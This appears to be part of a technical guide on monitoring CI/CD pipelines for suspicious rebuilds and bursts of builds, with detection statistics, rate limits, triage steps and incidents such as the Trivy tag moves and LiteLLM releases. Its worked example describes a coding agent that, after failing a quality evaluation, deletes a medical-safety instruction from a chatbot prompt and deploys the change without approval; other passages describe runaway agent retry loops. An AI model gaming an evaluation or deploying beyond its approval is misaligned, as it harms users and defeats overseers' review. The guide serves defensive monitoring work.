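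How much such a score improves the odds depends on how often the conditions occur together. Suppose one in ten repeats of a successful build comes from an account that is new to the workflow, which is also an invented figure. The 4 alerts a day would fall to about 13 a month, or about 40 a month at the TELUS rate, and a small team can read that many properly. However, an unauthorised rebuild would then have to meet two conditions to be noticed, and an intruder using the regular release engineer's account would meet only one of them.

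### Why flaky re-runs stay on the list

Ranking flaky re-runs lower in the alerts is safer than deleting them. Deleting them is the easiest way to make the alerts manageable, because two thirds of the manual re-runs in Ge and Zhang's data were flaky.

Ge and Zhang's definition of a flaky failure requires only that the code stayed the same between attempts. They examined samples of these failures by hand and found that many went away because somebody had changed something outside the repository. Six of the 15 dependency failures in their table ended when somebody uploaded a missing package. Other builds passed after a person refreshed an expired access token, added a user to a list of permitted accounts or deleted a conflicting artifact. As far as anyone knows, these were ordinary repairs. But if an intruder replaced a package in the company's own store and a failing build then passed, the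 log would show the same pattern, a failure followed by a success on one commit.

Release jobs are flaky too. *On the Diagnosis of Flaky Job Failures* (2025), an earlier paper by the TELUS researchers, gives the example of a job that builds a container image and fails, then passes on the third re-run. The image from that last re-run goes to the registry, so a team that discards flaky re-runs loses the record of how the image was produced.

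The number of attempts can help rank the flagged rebuilds. In Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues' data, the next run on the same commit passed 57.7% of the time after the first failure in a streak, but only 3.5% of the time after six or more. A build that succeeds on its second attempt is consistent with an unreliable test or a dropped connection. If it succeeds on its eighth, it is more likely that something outside the commit changed, and the team should find out what.

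Ge and Zhang trained several classifiers on build logs and details of the code change to recognise flaky failures before anyone re-runs them. The most precise classifier averaged 77% precision across ten projects, so roughly a quarter of the failures it flagged as flaky were not flaky by their labels. They excluded projects whose builds need passwords or keys because they couldn't repeat those builds. Release workflows usually need a password or key to publish anything, so their results are weak evidence about the builds that matter most here.

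At the invented company, about 18 of the 26 daily re-runs would be flaky. If somebody checked one in ten at random, they would have a 10% chance of catching an unauthorised rebuild among them. It is better to compare the recorded inputs of all 18, which a program can do easily. A person then needs to read only the cases in which the inputs changed, and the rest can stay in the log for any later investigation.

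### How far the rates carry over

The estimate of 26 alerts a day comes from popular open-source Java projects, which never release most of their builds. Other data produce very different estimates.

Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues found 147,638 runs with more than one attempt, about 0.5% of the runs in their study. They looked only at default branches and left out pull requests, where developers try out unfinished work. Release workflows usually run on the default branch, so this rate may be the closer comparison, and it would mean about 12 alerts a day.

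At the TELUS rate of 16.23% there would be 390. Aïdasso and colleagues counted jobs rather than whole builds, so the comparison is rough. But they grouped jobs by name, project and commit, which would also catch a job that ran again in a new build of an old commit. Their measure is therefore closer to the unchanged-commit rule than a count of re-runs is.

Because the range is 12 to 390, a company can't predict its alert rate from a published study. It can run the rule over several months of its own log, without alerting anyone, and count the repeats in each class. If there are hundreds, the scoring has to be in place before the first alert goes out, or people will learn to ignore the alerts.

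None of the studies examines the release pipelines of AI companies separately. Training and evaluation jobs rerun unchanged code by design, so they need their own baseline. Mixing them with release builds would make almost any rebuild look normal.

Coding agents complicate the baseline further. An agent that retries a build until the tests pass leaves the same trace as a developer with a flaky test, but more often. Ge and Zhang's data stop in August 2024. *GH-AWTrace* (2026) has since collected 4.1 million run records linked to 25,014 GitHub workflows that use AI agents. Researchers could use these records to measure how often such workflows repeat a build. It cautions that the logs are incomplete and that analysts should keep runs and attempts separate.

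## Flagging bursts of builds in quick succession

Scoring each rebuild separately can miss a program that starts forty builds in a few hours, because each build may look ordinary. To detect such a burst, a team has to count builds and know how many to expect.

### Count, window and key

A burst rule needs a threshold, a time window and a key, which is the field of the build record used to group builds for counting. The rule "ten builds of one workflow within an hour" has a threshold of 10, a window of an hour and the workflow as its key. A team can also count by actor, by repository or across the whole organisation.

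Suppose one of the invented company's 50 workflows jumps from 2 builds an hour to 12. That is six times the workflow's normal rate, but it raises the organisation's total only from 100 to 110, which is within the usual hourly variation. If each of the 50 workflows instead runs one extra build in an hour, no single workflow looks odd, but the organisation's total rises by half. It therefore makes sense to count builds by several keys at once, such as workflow and organisation.

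A count of builds by actor should use `triggering_actor`. If Alice starts a build and someone re-runs it from Ben's account, a count that uses `actor` would attribute the re-run to Alice.

Counting builds by clock hour can split a burst in two. Ten builds between 12:55 and 13:05 might count as five in one hour and five in the next. A sliding window, which covers the last 60 minutes each time a build starts, would count all ten together.

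### A threshold from the Poisson distribution

The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If a window contains λ builds on average, the probability of exactly n builds is

P(N = n) = e^(−λ) × λⁿ ÷ n!

Each of the company's workflows averages 2 builds an hour, so λ = 2. The probability of 8 or more in an hour is

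P(N ≥ 8) = 1 − [P(0) + P(1) + … + P(7)] = 1 − 0.9989 = 0.0011.

For a single workflow this would happen by chance about once in 900 hours. But the company makes 50 × 168 = 8,400 hourly counts a week, so it should expect

8,400 × 0.0011 ≈ 9 false alerts a week.

With a threshold of 10 the probability falls to 0.000046, and the false alerts to about 0.4 a week.

These figures are for fixed hours. A sliding window checks more intervals, so it would produce more false alerts by chance, about 3 a week at a threshold of 10. Raising the threshold to 11 would reduce that to about 0.6.

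### Why real builds cluster

Real builds break both Poisson assumptions. The rate isn't constant, because people work during the day. Suppose a workflow gets 5 builds an hour for eight hours and 0.5 an hour for the other sixteen. The average is still 2 an hour, but during the busy hours the probability of 10 or more builds in an hour is 0.032. Across 50 such workflows, the threshold of 10 would produce about 89 false alerts a week, all of them in working hours.

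Builds aren't independent, because one push can start a test workflow, a security scan and a release workflow together. In *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows*, Shah, Habib and colleagues (2026) retrieved 208,843 runs for 88,576 commits in pull requests by AI agents, or about 2.4 runs per commit. A merge queue, which tests approved changes in order before merging them, adds more builds. If it tests five changes, each on top of those before it, and the first fails, it has to retest the other four without the failed change, for a total of nine builds.

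Dependency bots also cause clusters of builds, since several libraries may publish updates on the same morning. GitHub's annual Octoverse report recorded over 30 million merged pull requests from Dependabot in the year to September 2026, according to @IT's summary, *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026).

The first correction is to count triggers instead of jobs or runs. Builds with the same repository, commit and event that start within a minute of each other probably come from one push, so the program can count them once. A workflow that tests the same code on twenty operating systems then adds only one to the count.

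The second is a separate baseline for each part of the week. In the example above, the company could set the threshold at 16 in working hours and 6 at other times. It would get about 0.3 false alerts a week and would notice six builds at three in the morning, which it would miss with a single threshold of 10. A baseline for each of the week's 168 hours would be less reliable, because eight weeks of history provide only eight counts for each hour. For an average of 2, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.5. Broader groups of hours, such as weekday evenings, give steadier estimates.

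Some clustering remains even then, and a negative binomial distribution can allow for it. In a Poisson distribution the variance, which measures how widely the counts spread, always equals the mean. The negative binomial has an extra parameter, r, that lets the variance be larger:

variance = μ + μ² ÷ r

Here μ is the mean. If a workflow's counts have a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, then r = 2, and the probability of at least m builds simplifies to

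P(N ≥ m) = (m + 2) ÷ 2^(m+1).

The table shows what this does to the false alerts across 50 workflows.

| Threshold (builds an hour) | False alerts a week, Poisson | False alerts a week, negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 164 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 49 |
| 12 | 0.01 | 14 |
| 18 | under 0.001 | 0.3 |

A team that set a threshold of 10 using the Poisson formula could get over a hundred times as many alerts as it planned for. The team has to estimate the variance from its own log. It should remove past incidents first, because a weekend of runaway builds would inflate the variance and raise the threshold for detecting the next incident.

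### Slow rises

A threshold of 18 leaves a lot of room. A script could start 12 builds an hour all week, six times the normal rate, without an alert. A cumulative-sum detector closes much of this gap by adding up small excesses from hour to hour:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − (μ + a))

Here xₜ is the number of builds in hour t, μ is the normal rate and a is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum S grows when xₜ is above μ + a and shrinks when xₜ is below it, but never drops below zero. When S reaches a limit, the program raises an alert and resets S to zero.

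In an example run with μ = 2, an allowance of 1 and a limit of 12, an agent begins launching extra builds in hour 4.

| Hour | Builds | Builds minus 3 | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | +3 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | +1 | 6 |
| 7 | 7 | +4 | 10 |
| 8 | 5 | +2 | 12, alert |

No hour has more than 7 builds, so even the threshold of 8 would not have triggered an alert. The cumulative sum raises an alert in the fifth hour of the rise. It would detect a jump to 12 builds an hour in two hours, and a rise to 4 in about twelve. A rise to 3 might go undetected for a long time, because the allowance offsets it.

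If the counts were Poisson, false alerts for one workflow would be at least 9,400 hours apart on average, or fewer than one a week across all 50 workflows. Clustered builds make false alerts more frequent, as they do with fixed thresholds, so the team should test the limit on past data. If the build rate changes over the day, μ should be the baseline for the hour being checked.

### What runaway automation looks like

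In April 2026 GitHub capped workflow re-runs at 50. GitHub's *Actions workflows are limited to 50 reruns* explains that some automations were trying to re-run a single workflow hundreds of times, which put extra load on the system. Re-running only some of the jobs also counts towards the limit. Anyone who exceeds it gets a failed check with a note about the limit.

A simple script can produce a burst of builds. Suppose an agent re-runs a failing build every five minutes until it passes, but the build fails because a password has expired. Without a cap, the agent would make 288 attempts a day. The log would contain one commit and one run number, with `run_attempt` going up by one every five minutes. A person retrying a flaky build would be unlikely to keep going overnight. GitHub's cap on re-runs stops the agent after a little over four hours, but an agent that starts a fresh build each time,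 or pushes a trivial commit, never reaches the cap.

A workflow that triggers itself leaves a different pattern in the log. If it reformats the code and pushes the result, and that push starts it again, the log shows new commits from one bot account, each arriving seconds after the previous build ended. If every build starts two more and each takes five minutes, the tenth doubling comes in under an hour and adds 1,024 builds.

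The gaps between builds help distinguish builds started by programs from those started by people. In a Poisson process, the standard deviation of the gaps equals their average. If the gaps average five minutes with a standard deviation of ten seconds, a program is almost certainly timing the builds. Scheduled builds are just as regular, so the team should exclude them before calculating.

### The growth of builds started by agents

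A threshold can also go out of date because legitimate automation grows. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) reports GitHub figures showing that GitHub Actions ran 3.26 billion times in September 2026, more than four times as often as a year earlier. Pushes rose 4.9 times over the same period. GitHub itself seems to have underestimated the growth. According to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First’ as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis* (2026), it started work on ten times its capacity in October 2025, but by February 2026 it had decided it needed to plan for thirty times.

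GitHub attributes the growth in builds to coding agents. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026) reports its main evidence: agents started 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and over 40% in September. Agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March, according to @IT. These numbers imply that agents account for a little over half of the increase in pull requests, and that pull requests without a detected agent also grew by more than 80%. GitHub may have failed to detect some agents. It also sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in attributing the growth to them, but the growth in total builds doesn't depend on which ones it attributes to agents.

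If the invented company's builds quadrupled in the same way, each workflow would average 8 an hour. The old threshold of 10 would then trigger alerts in 28% of each workflow's hours, or about 2,400 times a week across all workflows. The team therefore has to recalculate its baselines from recent weeks. But if the program does this automatically every night, a runaway agent that nobody stops gradually becomes part of the baseline. A person should review any large increase before it is treated as normal.

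An agent often responds to a failed build by starting another, so failures can lead to bursts. Shah and colleagues analysed 61,837 build runs started by agents' pull requests and found that repositories with more of these pull requests tended to have lower success rates. The rank correlation was ρ = −0.34, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse ranking. This correlation is weak and doesn't show that the agents caused the failures, because busy repositories may attract more agents and also have stricter tests.

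The table gives their figures for each agent. It leaves out 558 runs from repositories with no recorded programming language.

| Agent | Runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Devin | 43,852 | 77.4% |
| Copilot | 14,179 | 93.3% |
| Cursor | 3,031 | 72.4% |
| Codex | 180 | 94.4% |
| Claude | 37 | 64.9% |

The figure for Claude comes from 24 successes in 37 runs. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 49% and 78%. They probably aren't independent, as the researchers acknowledge, because a repository may have several related workflows. The failed pull requests in their monthly analysis date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the table shouldn't be used to judge current agents. It supports their advice to track each agent's commits separately, since a single baseline for "agents" would combine quite different rates.

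### A burst spread over many repositories

In October 2026, intruders used stolen GitHub credentials to add a workflow to tens of thousands of repositories. Its name suggested a security audit, but it collected passwords and access keys, including keys for AI services, and sent them to an outside server. Security researchers linked the attack to GhostAction, a campaign first seen in September 2025.

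The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) quotes a timeline from the security company StepSecurity. One well-known developer's account pushed the credential-stealing workflow to 27 repositories, starting at 13:20 UTC. Later that day, another developer's account pushed it to 318 repositories between 21:10 and 21:26, or about one every three seconds.

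In each of the 318 repositories, a familiar account added just one file in one commit, and a new workflow ran. Run counts per workflow or per repository would have stayed far below any sensible threshold. The rule for unchanged commits wouldn't have helped either, because the commit was new. A detector that covered only known release workflows would have missed the planted one, so the log has to cover every workflow in the organisation.

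The program can detect the burst by counting how many different repositories one account pushes to within an hour. Few people would reach 27, let alone 318. A bot that updates libraries might, so it needs its own baseline. The program can also count how many repositories receive a new workflow file with the same name. Matching on the name works better here than matching on the file's hash, because the attacker listed each repository's own secrets in its copy of the file. An organisation that rolls out a shared workflow would trigger the same alert, but it should be able to point to an approved change.

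A single build can also be suspicious if the repository is usually inactive. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (2026) reports that researchers at Socket, a security company, found the workflow even in repositories inactive for a decade. If a repository normally has one build a year, the probability of a build in any given hour is 1 ÷ 8,760, or about 0.0001. A build there is therefore less likely than eight in an hour from a workflow that averages two an hour. A company with 300 such repositories could flag every build in them and average less than one false alert a day.

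Other waves were harder to spot by speed. Between 31 August and 30 September, the campaign reached only 772 public repositories, belonging to 373 users and organisations. An owner with two affected repositories in a month has no burst to detect, so the pattern appears only in a count across many owners, such as the one by GitGuardian, another security company. GitHub's approval controls stopped most of the planted workflows in that period, but the attackers still took 26 secrets from 13 repositories. ENTER.CO's *Hackers robaron accesos de GitHub y apuntaron a claves de OpenAI* reports that GitGuardian later put the October total at about 1,900 accounts and more than 30,000 repositories, or about 16 repositories per account, with most of the activity on 8 and 9 October. GitHub began blocking the malicious workflow on 9 October, and GitGuardian says that the waves of 10 and 12 October obtained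 no secrets. The total stolen earlier in October is unknown.

A burst detector that ignores runs awaiting approval can miss an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens* describes a campaign in which intruders planted workflows on more than 13,500 branches. Since 28 July 2026, GitHub has held suspicious runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them, and every public run that the security company Wiz examined was still waiting, with the status `action_required`. Ignoring runs with that status is a good way to reduce alerts about re-runs, but a burst detector that did so would have missed all the public runs Wiz examined. The hold doesn't cover private repositories, and the workflows ran there.

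In the other campaign, in November, the intruder deleted the planted runs and their logs soon after the runs started. Often only a skipped run number remained, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026). A program that checked GitHub for new builds every five minutes could have missed those runs, so the detector should receive a notification when each build starts.

### Brakes, and what they cost

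A loop that doubles the number of builds each round can start a thousand builds before anyone reads the alert. Automatic limits can slow a burst in the meantime, but they also delay people who have done nothing wrong.

A concurrency limit sets how many builds of a workflow can run at once. For a release workflow the limit is often one. If it stays in force until the rollout has finished, it prevents the collisions that Gavrilov and Ylli recorded, in which a second artifact arrived while the first was still rolling out. But builds can queue up. If a build takes ten minutes and developers merge a change every five, the twelfth change waits 55 minutes. The team can cancel all waiting builds except the newest, but then some commits never get a build of their own, and it becomes harder to find the change that broke something. A concurrency limit also doesn't restrict the total number of builds,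 because a one-minute build could still run 60 times an hour. The limit spreads a burst out over time, so the detector should count builds when somebody requests them, not when they start.

A cool-down period makes an account wait before it can build again. If the wait starts at five minutes and doubles after every failure, the agent with the expired password gets 8 retries in a day, compared with 288 if it retried every five minutes. But a developer whose builds fail because of a network outage would have to wait 40 minutes before her fourth retry, even if the network is back. The team could avoid this by applying the wait only to programs. It should also apply the wait to each combination of agent and workflow, because a wait tied to one commit would end as soon as the agent pushed another. That would also slow down an agent that is making real progress.

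A build budget limits how many builds each agent can start over a longer period. One common method gives the agent a stock of permits that refills at a steady rate. In this example it holds up to 10 permits and gains 4 an hour:

```
on each build request from an agent:
    permits = min(10, permits + 4 × hours since last request)
    if permits >= 1:
        permits = permits - 1
        start the build
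    else:
        hold the build and notify the agent's owner
```

An agent with a budget of 10 builds that refills at 4 an hour can start at most 10 + 4 × 24 = 106 builds in a day, even if it malfunctions. But if it needs 30 builds in an hour for a large, legitimate change, it gets 14 in that hour and the other 16 over the next four hours, unless its owner approves more. Each agent needs its own budget and identity, because one runaway agent would use up a shared budget.

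A similar budget can apply to retries alone. Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* reports that, after an outage in August 2026, GitHub said it was adding retry limits and retry budgets between its own services to prevent "retry storms". If the invented company limited re-runs to 5% of its 2,400 daily builds, it would allow 120 a day, well above the 26 it expects. That might not be enough when a registry fails and every team needs to retry.

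Per-account limits offer only partial protection against intruders. In October, a limit of 50 repositories an hour would have held back most of the second account's builds but allowed all 27 from the first. An intruder with many accounts would also get a separate limit for each one.

The remaining safeguard stops a workflow from triggering itself. GitHub's rule against such loops covers only pushes and other events that a workflow causes with its built-in token, so a team that gives an agent a separate credential loses that protection. The team can set the workflow to ignore commits from the agent's account, or record which build triggered each new one and stop the chain after three builds. If the workflow ignores the agent's commits, a person has to start the builds that test them. Limiting the length of the chain avoids this but may interrupt a release that legitimately passes through four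 workflows.

Comments can also cause loops, when an agent answers a comment and its answer triggers the agent again. Restricting which accounts can start the workflow prevents this if the agent's own account is excluded. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) examined workflows that call a coding agent and found such a restriction in 85% of those that issues or comments can trigger, but reported the opposite pattern for scheduled and manually started workflows. The figures come from workflow files rather than observed runs, so they don't show how often loops occur.

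All of these controls can get in the way during an outage, when an engineer may need several builds within minutes to restore the service. The team can give her a logged override, like the one Google has for unreviewed code. Builds made under the override should still be included in the burst counts, because an intruder with her password could use it too.

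## Working out what an alert means

An alert from either detector means only that a build was unusual, and someone still has to find out why. Most alerts have mundane causes, so investigators should order their checks to resolve those alerts quickly, but they should not close an alert on the basis of a single reassuring fact.

### Five questions in order

1. Who or what started the build?
2. Could it publish or deploy anything?
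3. Did the inputs or the artifact change?
4. Is there an approval for what changed?
5. Did anything reach production?

A program can look up most of the answers in the log and attach them to the alert, so the reviewer only has to handle the questions that need judgement or a phone call.

To find out who or what started the build, the reviewer can check the log for the trigger and the account, but someone other than the account's owner may have used it. If the account belongs to a developer, the reviewer should ask her by phone or in person, because an intruder with her password may be reading her messages. "What did you release last night?" is a better question than "Did you start run 314?", since she may say yes to a run number she doesn't remember. If an agent started the build, the agent's own log should contain the request at the same minute.

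An alert about a build with no credentials for the registry or the servers can usually wait until morning. The exception is a build that can read other passwords, because the workflows planted in October 2026 stole secrets without releasing anything.

For the third, the reviewer compares the lines of the input digest with those of the last approved build. If the workflow line has changed, she should read that difference first, because the workflow file determines which source the build uses and which secrets it can read.

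For the fourth, the reviewer checks whether somebody else approved this exact version and whether anybody has recently relaxed the approval rules. If the alert is serious, she should also ask the approver.

The last answer comes from comparing the build's digest with those in the registry and on the servers. If something unapproved is running, containment starts at once, before anyone knows the reason. So when a build could publish, it makes sense for a second person to check production while the first is still on the phone.

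### Four explanations and their evidence

| Evidence | Ordinary retry | Runaway automation | Review bypassed by an insider | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | the usual developer, who remembers it | a bot or agent, or a developer whose token it uses | an employee, who can say why | a familiar account, whose owner knows nothing about it |
| Timing | soon after a failure | regular gaps, or seconds after the last build ended | often near a deadline or an outage | often outside the owner's hours |
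| What changed | nothing, or an approved input | nothing, or a string of small commits | the one thing the person wanted changed | often the workflow file, the source or a version tag |
| Approval | covers the build | a standing rule that nobody wrote with a loop in mind | missing, or the person went round it | missing, or from a second stolen account |
| Afterwards | the builds stop once one passes | the builds go on until someone stops them | the records stay in place | deleted runs, new tokens, logins from unknown machines |

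No single row settles the matter. Retries at TELUS often came hours after the first build, and plenty of developers work at night.

The last two columns are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases someone uses a valid account to do something it has permission to do. Login records can help, since they show which machine and network the account used. The employee's own explanation is less helpful, because someone who bypassed the review has a reason to claim that her password was stolen. For the first hour, it is safer to assume theft. If that is wrong, an employee has lost access to her account for a morning, which is much less harmful than leaving an intruder in it.

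### One alert from start to finish

At 03:26 on a Saturday, the on-call engineer at the invented company gets an alert. The chatbot's release workflow has built Thursday's commit four times since 02:40. Each build began with a manual start from the account of a developer called Carol.

Four builds are too few for the burst rule, which needs six outside working hours. The alert comes from the rebuild score:

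| Build | Earlier success | Can publish | New account | New trigger | Unapproved input | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:40 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 02:55 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 03:10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 03:25 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

Carol's merges start this workflow every week, so her account isn't new to it. Starting it manually is new at 02:40 but no longer new at 02:55. The first three builds would have waited for a review within a day, and only the fourth reaches the 7 points needed for an immediate review.

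The engineer first tries to find out who is sending the requests. They come 15 minutes apart, to within a few seconds, so a program is sending them. It could be a malfunctioning agent or an intruder's script using Carol's token. She phones Carol, who says she had left a coding agent running with her token on Friday evening to work on a failed quality evaluation. This is plausible, but Carol was asleep at three and can't say what the agent did.

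The build could certainly publish, because the workflow builds an image, deploys it to trial servers that handle 1% of users, and runs the evaluation there.

The first three builds have the same input digest as Thursday's release. The fourth has a different configuration line. Carol's account edited the system prompt at 03:21, and the new version lacks the instruction to refer medical questions to a doctor. Thursday's approval covers the commit and the old prompt, but nobody approved the new prompt. The trial servers don't require approval, so they didn't block the build.

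At 03:40 the engineer finds that the new image has been running on the trial servers for nine minutes. She restores Thursday's image and then goes back to working out who deployed the new one.

The agent's log contains all four build requests and the prompt edit, at matching times, which is the strongest evidence available that the agent made them. The evaluation had marked the chatbot down for not answering medical questions, and after three failures the agent deleted the instruction not to answer them. Carol's token had been used only from the machine where the agent runs. If the prompt edit had been missing from the agent's log, the engineer would have had to treat the token as stolen, even if everything else had matched.

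This was runaway automation that also bypassed a review, and the deployment was unauthorised although nobody meant any harm. An alert can belong to two categories. If the agent had had its own identity, Carol could have answered the first question in seconds.

### Moved tags and releases without a build

The table also has to work on incidents that nobody invented. In March 2026, one intrusion led to another through a security tool.

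Trivy is Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known weaknesses in software. Many teams run it through the Trivy action, a ready-made step for GitHub workflows, which they refer to by a version tag such as "0.34.2". On 19 March, intruders used stolen credentials to move 76 of the action's 77 version tags to malicious code, according to GitHub's security advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026). The tags pointed to the malicious code for about 12 hours.

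A team that used the action would have had little to notice. Its own commit and the text of its workflow file were unchanged, and the job finished with the usual output because the real scan ran after the malicious code. Only the commit that the action's tag pointed to had changed. An input digest shows this change only if its workflow line records that commit.

The replacement commits left traces of their own, which Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) lists:

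- GitHub had signed the original commits, and the replacements had no signature.
- A replacement carried the date of the original release, in 2021 for example, but its parent commit dated from March 2026.
- Each replacement changed one file, where the original had changed several.

All the replacements also had the same file tree, so a log with tree hashes would have shown dozens of versions from different years with identical files, which can't happen in a project that is still changing.

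GitHub's release pages showed an "Immutable" badge beside the moved tags. Aqua Security suspects that the attacker locked the releases after moving the tags, so the badge was no evidence that a tag still pointed to its original commit.

The second half of the chain concerns LiteLLM, an open-source gateway through which programs call language models from many providers. On 24 March, somebody published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public store for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that early evidence suggested a direct upload that bypassed the project's CI service. The team believed the credentials had leaked through Trivy, which it ran in its own pipeline. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* notes that neither version had a matching release in the official repository. The attack was discovered because the package crashed inside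 a code editor.

Two images of Trivy itself fit the same pattern. Openwall (2026), a security project, relayed a finding that versions 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 appeared on Docker Hub, a public image registry, without any GitHub release or tag.

Two simple checks cover these cases:

Every five minutes, a script checks each version tag that our workflows use and raises a "moved tag" alert if the tag points to a different commit than it did at the last check.

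    for each new artifact under our name in any registry:
        if no build in the log has the same digest:
            alert "no matching build"
```

LiteLLM's packages were available for only about 40 minutes, so an hourly check could have come too late. The first check needs an exception for short tags such as "v4", which many projects move on purpose with every release, but a full version number shouldn't move.

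In the triage table, both incidents fall under stolen credentials, mainly because of what changed. The timing row doesn't help, because the tags moved at 17:43 UTC on a Thursday, when many developers are at work.

Once a team finds one bad release, it also has to check the earlier ones. LiteLLM checked its last 20 versions by hand, had an outside firm review the result, and reported no signs of tampering.

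### When every record is there

The check for a matching build can miss a malicious release that the project's own pipeline built. This happened to LiteLLM seven months later, on 21 October 2026, when its "own release pipeline built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026). The release had a build whose digest matched the package, and it also had an approval.

The intruder had credentials for three engineers' accounts. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the intruder used one account to change the pipeline and trigger the release, another to approve it, and the third to delete the workflow records. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that the intruder used an owner's token to switch off branch protection before replacing the workflow.

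The answers to the five questions are mixed here. Familiar accounts started and approved the release, so a reviewer who stopped at the approval would have closed the alert. The answer to the third question shows the problem, because the build record named `Berri-AI/litellm` as the source and the real repository is `BerriAI/litellm`. People easily miss a hyphen, so a program should compare the source with an exact list of permitted repositories. The disabled branch protection and the deleted runs were also warning signs, regardless of what the release contained.

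Approval from a second account adds assurance only to the extent that the two accounts are separate. LiteLLM had previously required approval from an account tied to a specific device. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, which relays the project's analysis, reports that the team had relaxed this rule earlier in the week so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. According to IT-Administrator, the team made the change to deliver daily bug fixes to customers. A reviewer who knew of the change would have had good reason to phone both engineers.

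The project had earlier chances to stop the attack. In May it had mistakenly put a master key in a public repository and flagged the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October the intruder used the key to get the owner's token, then ran workflows that collected the other engineers' tokens. Those runs, on a release team's repositories, were probably easier to recognise as strange than the release itself.

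The first account of the theft was partly wrong. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM believed that the tokens had come from the logs of an exposed internal deployment. Two days later it published a corrected analysis and left the original updates online with a warning. Anyone who triages alerts will sometimes have to correct an earlier explanation, so the notes on an alert should keep each explanation with its date and the evidence for it at that time.

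### The Grok prompt and a review that somebody went round

xAI's admission that somebody got round its prompt review in May 2025 puts the Grok incident in the third or fourth column of the table and doesn't decide between them. Neowin points out that xAI did not disclose who was responsible. One of the promised remedies suggests an insider: Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's plan for extra checks on what its own employees can do to the prompt. But a company might well add those checks after a theft too. The hour proves little either. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, puts the change at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, which would stand out against any baseline of working hours but fits both explanations.

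Outsiders need a log of the prompt edits to settle it. The five questions then work for a prompt just as they do for code.

xAI also promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on each change. Readers can then check what xAI says the prompt is. To know that the servers use the same text, somebody inside the company has to compare the hash of the published prompt with the hash of the live one.

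### Wrong code on the main branch, and no attacker

On 23 April 2026, a fault at GitHub put incorrect merges on its customers' main branches. It affected teams that used a merge queue with squash merging, which combines a pull request's commits into one. When the queue merged several pull requests as a group, a later merge could undo the changes from an earlier one. GitHub (2026) counted 658 affected repositories and 2,092 affected pull requests.

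The fault lasted from 16:05 to 20:43 UTC, according to GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026). In that notice, GitHub warned teams that used squash or rebase merging, but it later said that only squash merges were affected. The Stack reports that GitHub's alerts did not detect the problem and that the company learned of it from customers. GitHub's chief operating officer called it an edge case that the tests did not cover.

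A reviewer would find that developers had merged their own approved proposals in the normal way. The builds were first builds of new commits, at a normal rate, and the artifacts matched them. Every record was present, yet no reviewer had agreed to the code on the main branch. If one of the lost changes was a security fix, the next release brought the weakness back.

Comparing each merge with the change its reviewers approved would have caught this. Suppose the first proposal in a group repairs the login page and the second corrects a help text. The faulty second merge corrects the help text but also restores the old login page, so it changes two files when its reviewers approved a change to only one. A program can compare the approved changes with the merged ones and raise an alert when they don't match. It should compare the content as well as the file names, in case both proposals edited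 the same file.

None of the table's four columns fits, so the table needs a fifth explanation, a fault in the platform. The best sign of a platform fault is that unrelated teams have the same problem at the same time. The provider's status page is worth checking early, but a page showing no incidents doesn't rule out a fault, because customers found this one before GitHub's alerts detected it.

### A single quiet build of a new commit

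An intruder who makes one new commit and releases it once triggers neither of the two main signals, because the rebuild rule doesn't apply to new commits and the burst count rises by only one. LiteLLM 1.107.0 was such a release, in a week when the team was preparing daily bug fixes. Trivy 0.69.4 was another, which the intruders released on 19 March, at about the time they moved the tags. It had a new tag, a new commit and a build from the project's regular release automation.

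Both releases depended on changes to the pipeline's instructions. In Trivy's case, the commit added an option that skipped a validation step. Other detectors, three of them public, can look for such changes.

The most general comes from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Poisoned Pipeline Execution via SaaS CI/CD Workflows* (2025) concentrates on proposals from forks, which are outsiders' copies of a repository. It combines several weak signs:

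- a proposal from a fork that changes pipeline or build files;
- encoded text in a commit message or branch name;
- a trigger such as `pull_request_target`, which can give a build for an outside proposal access to the repository's secrets;
- unusually frequent access to those secrets;
- an artifact that contains encoded data or an unfamiliar web address.

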